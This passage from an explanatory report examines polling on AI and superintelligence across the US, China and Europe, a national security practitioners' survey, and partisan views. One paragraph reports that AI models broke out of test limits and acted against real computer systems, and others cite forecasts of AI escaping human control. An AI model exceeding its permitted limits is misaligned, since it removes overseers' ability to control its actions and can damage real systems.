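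The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, polled 2,000 Americans in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute chose the questions, but a more neutral comparison in the 2018 survey also found wariness of more capable AI. Respondents were less supportive of developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person than of developing AI in general, by a modest 0.24 points on a five-point scale.

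### Opinion in China and Europe

There is little evidence that opinions about AI differ noticeably between countries whose governments talk about it differently, as they should if official language had a large effect. In a seven-country survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agreement that "AI requires regulation" was substantial everywhere. It was highest in China, Britain and the United States, somewhat lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in South Africa and India.

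The Chinese government tells its citizens that it regulates AI well, and the US government has told Americans that regulation would help China, yet both publics rank near the top in support for regulation. Their answers may not mean the same thing, however. A Chinese respondent who supports regulation is agreeing with the government and might hesitate to disagree with it in a survey, while an American who gives the same answer may be criticising the president.

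People who saw AI as very risky supported regulation more, and so did those who knew more about AI. The comparison covers only seven countries, which differ in many other ways, so it can't rule out an effect of official language in any of them.

European concern about AI also predates the current official vocabulary. In 2017, years before Britain's summit on AI safety and von der Leyen's prediction of human-like AI, 88% of people in the European Union agreed that AI and robots need careful management. In the American survey a year later, 82% agreed.

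*People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports a global poll which found that much of the world now sees China, not the United States, as the leading AI power. This is consistent with what Chinese diplomats said about DeepSeek, but also with people's experience of using good, free Chinese models.

### Why Trump's online vote is not a poll

In the Truth Social vote that Stanciuc reported, 65% of roughly 50,000 voters chose "super intelligence". The voters were not a random sample of Americans, but people who use Trump's own social network, saw the post and wanted to answer. A random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of only about 0.4 percentage points, but a margin of error covers only chance variation in random sampling, so it doesn't account for voters selecting themselves.

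More votes don't make an unrepresentative poll accurate. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected over two million postal ballots and predicted that President Roosevelt would lose. He won by a landslide. The prediction was wrong because the people who returned the ballots were not typical voters.

The poll also offered only one alternative, "superior intelligence", and no option to keep "artificial intelligence", which Trump had already told his followers was inaccurate. According to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026), he had to change an earlier version after one of the proposed names angered some religious followers. The vote therefore shows which of two names a group of Trump's followers preferred, but not whether they liked either one better than the old name, or what other Americans think.

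A proper test would randomly assign half of a representative sample to a question about "artificial intelligence" and the other half to the same question about "Super Intelligence". The 2018 survey similarly varied its wording between "AI", "robots" and "AI and robots", which made no significant difference to how many people wanted careful management. "Super" might have a larger effect because it sounds like a claim about how capable the machines are. It could make people more impressed, more frightened or both.

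### What national security practitioners expect

Official language also reaches the people who write it and act on it. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 Americans who work on national security, 87% of whom were serving or had served in the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey from 30 April to 15 July 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute.

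The practitioners' median forecast for AGI, which the survey defined as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. Their median forecast for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, although 20 people thought it would never happen. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of the answers ranging from 15% to 75%.

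They were less pessimistic about the worst outcomes. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. The median estimate at the Harvard event was 70% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Part of the gap comes from the wording, since the Harvard question assumed that nothing would impede AI development and included disempowerment, which is a much broader outcome than extinction.

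In the foreword, the institute's leaders write that most respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable, but only 56 of the 111 practitioners gave usable answers about both the risk and the acceptable level. Of those 56, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16% put it in the same range. So about 25 of the 111 thought that the risk exceeded what society should accept, well short of a majority.

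The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The practitioners were divided when asked to weigh speed against safety: 38% wanted a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed, and only 2% strongly prioritised speed. Just 10% would prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, roughly what a race to AGI would produce. More than half (54%) thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 61% wanted arms control agreements for AI weapons.

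The practitioners and the public agree most on human control. Some 96% of practitioners said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and about 80% of the public wanted the government to keep AI in general under human control. But practitioners most often named deliberate misuse by adversaries as a top threat (72%), while the public put jobs near the top. This difference is partly because the practitioners were asked about national security, and many might also say they worry about unemployment if asked.

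The 111 participants may not represent everyone in their profession. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited them through professional networks and suggestions from other participants, and 85% worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. People who think AI matters were more likely to take part. Some rejected the vocabulary altogether, and one wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy."

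### Other reasons why people worry

Many Americans fear losing their jobs to automation without any prompting from government. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night along the motorway near his home. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which stressing job losses to automation increased support for regulating AI, but only among people who knew more about technology. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners would mobilise more people by talking about jobs, relationships and mental health than by talking about human extinction.

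Theusch also mentioned *The Terminator*, a 1984 film in which machines try to wipe out humanity. A fear of AI escaping control could therefore come from this film, which is older than any government's talk of superintelligence.

People's views of AI also vary with whether they use it, but not consistently. Gallup found that people who don't use AI are more likely than users to expect it to worsen national security risks. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may be more likely to use it. But adults under 30 are among the heaviest users, and in the AP-NORC poll they were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60.

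There was also a lot of alarming news by September 2026. In July and August, several developers disclosed that AI models had broken out of the limits set for them during tests and acted against real computer systems. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies then signed a letter warning that AI might soon advance beyond anyone's ability to control it. The practitioners had finished their survey before the first disclosure that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, so those incidents can't explain the practitioners' answers, though they could easily have influenced the public's. Two weeks before the AP-NORC interviews, the heads of some of the largest AI companies also called for slower development, and people may find a warning more convincing when it comes from the companies selling the product.

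Party loyalty clearly plays some part. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and Republicans were more likely to want the government to prioritise competing with China. Both differences fit what Trump had been saying. But although he had also told his supporters that the safety warnings were a hoax, more than half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast. His posts may have kept that share from being even higher, but nobody polled the same people before he wrote them.

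AI is also less partisan than many subjects. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why it had not become strongly polarising. Party leaders should therefore have less influence over opinion on AI, since people can follow their party only if they know where it stands. In the AP-NORC poll, the largest group of respondents trusted neither party on AI.

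Even a direct appeal to national security didn't win over all Republicans. In February 2026 the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the armed forces use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, polled 1,976 adults that month. Among those who had heard of the dispute, 50% thought penalising the company would be government overreach and 35% thought it was necessary for national security. Among Republicans, 44% called it necessary and 39% called it overreach.
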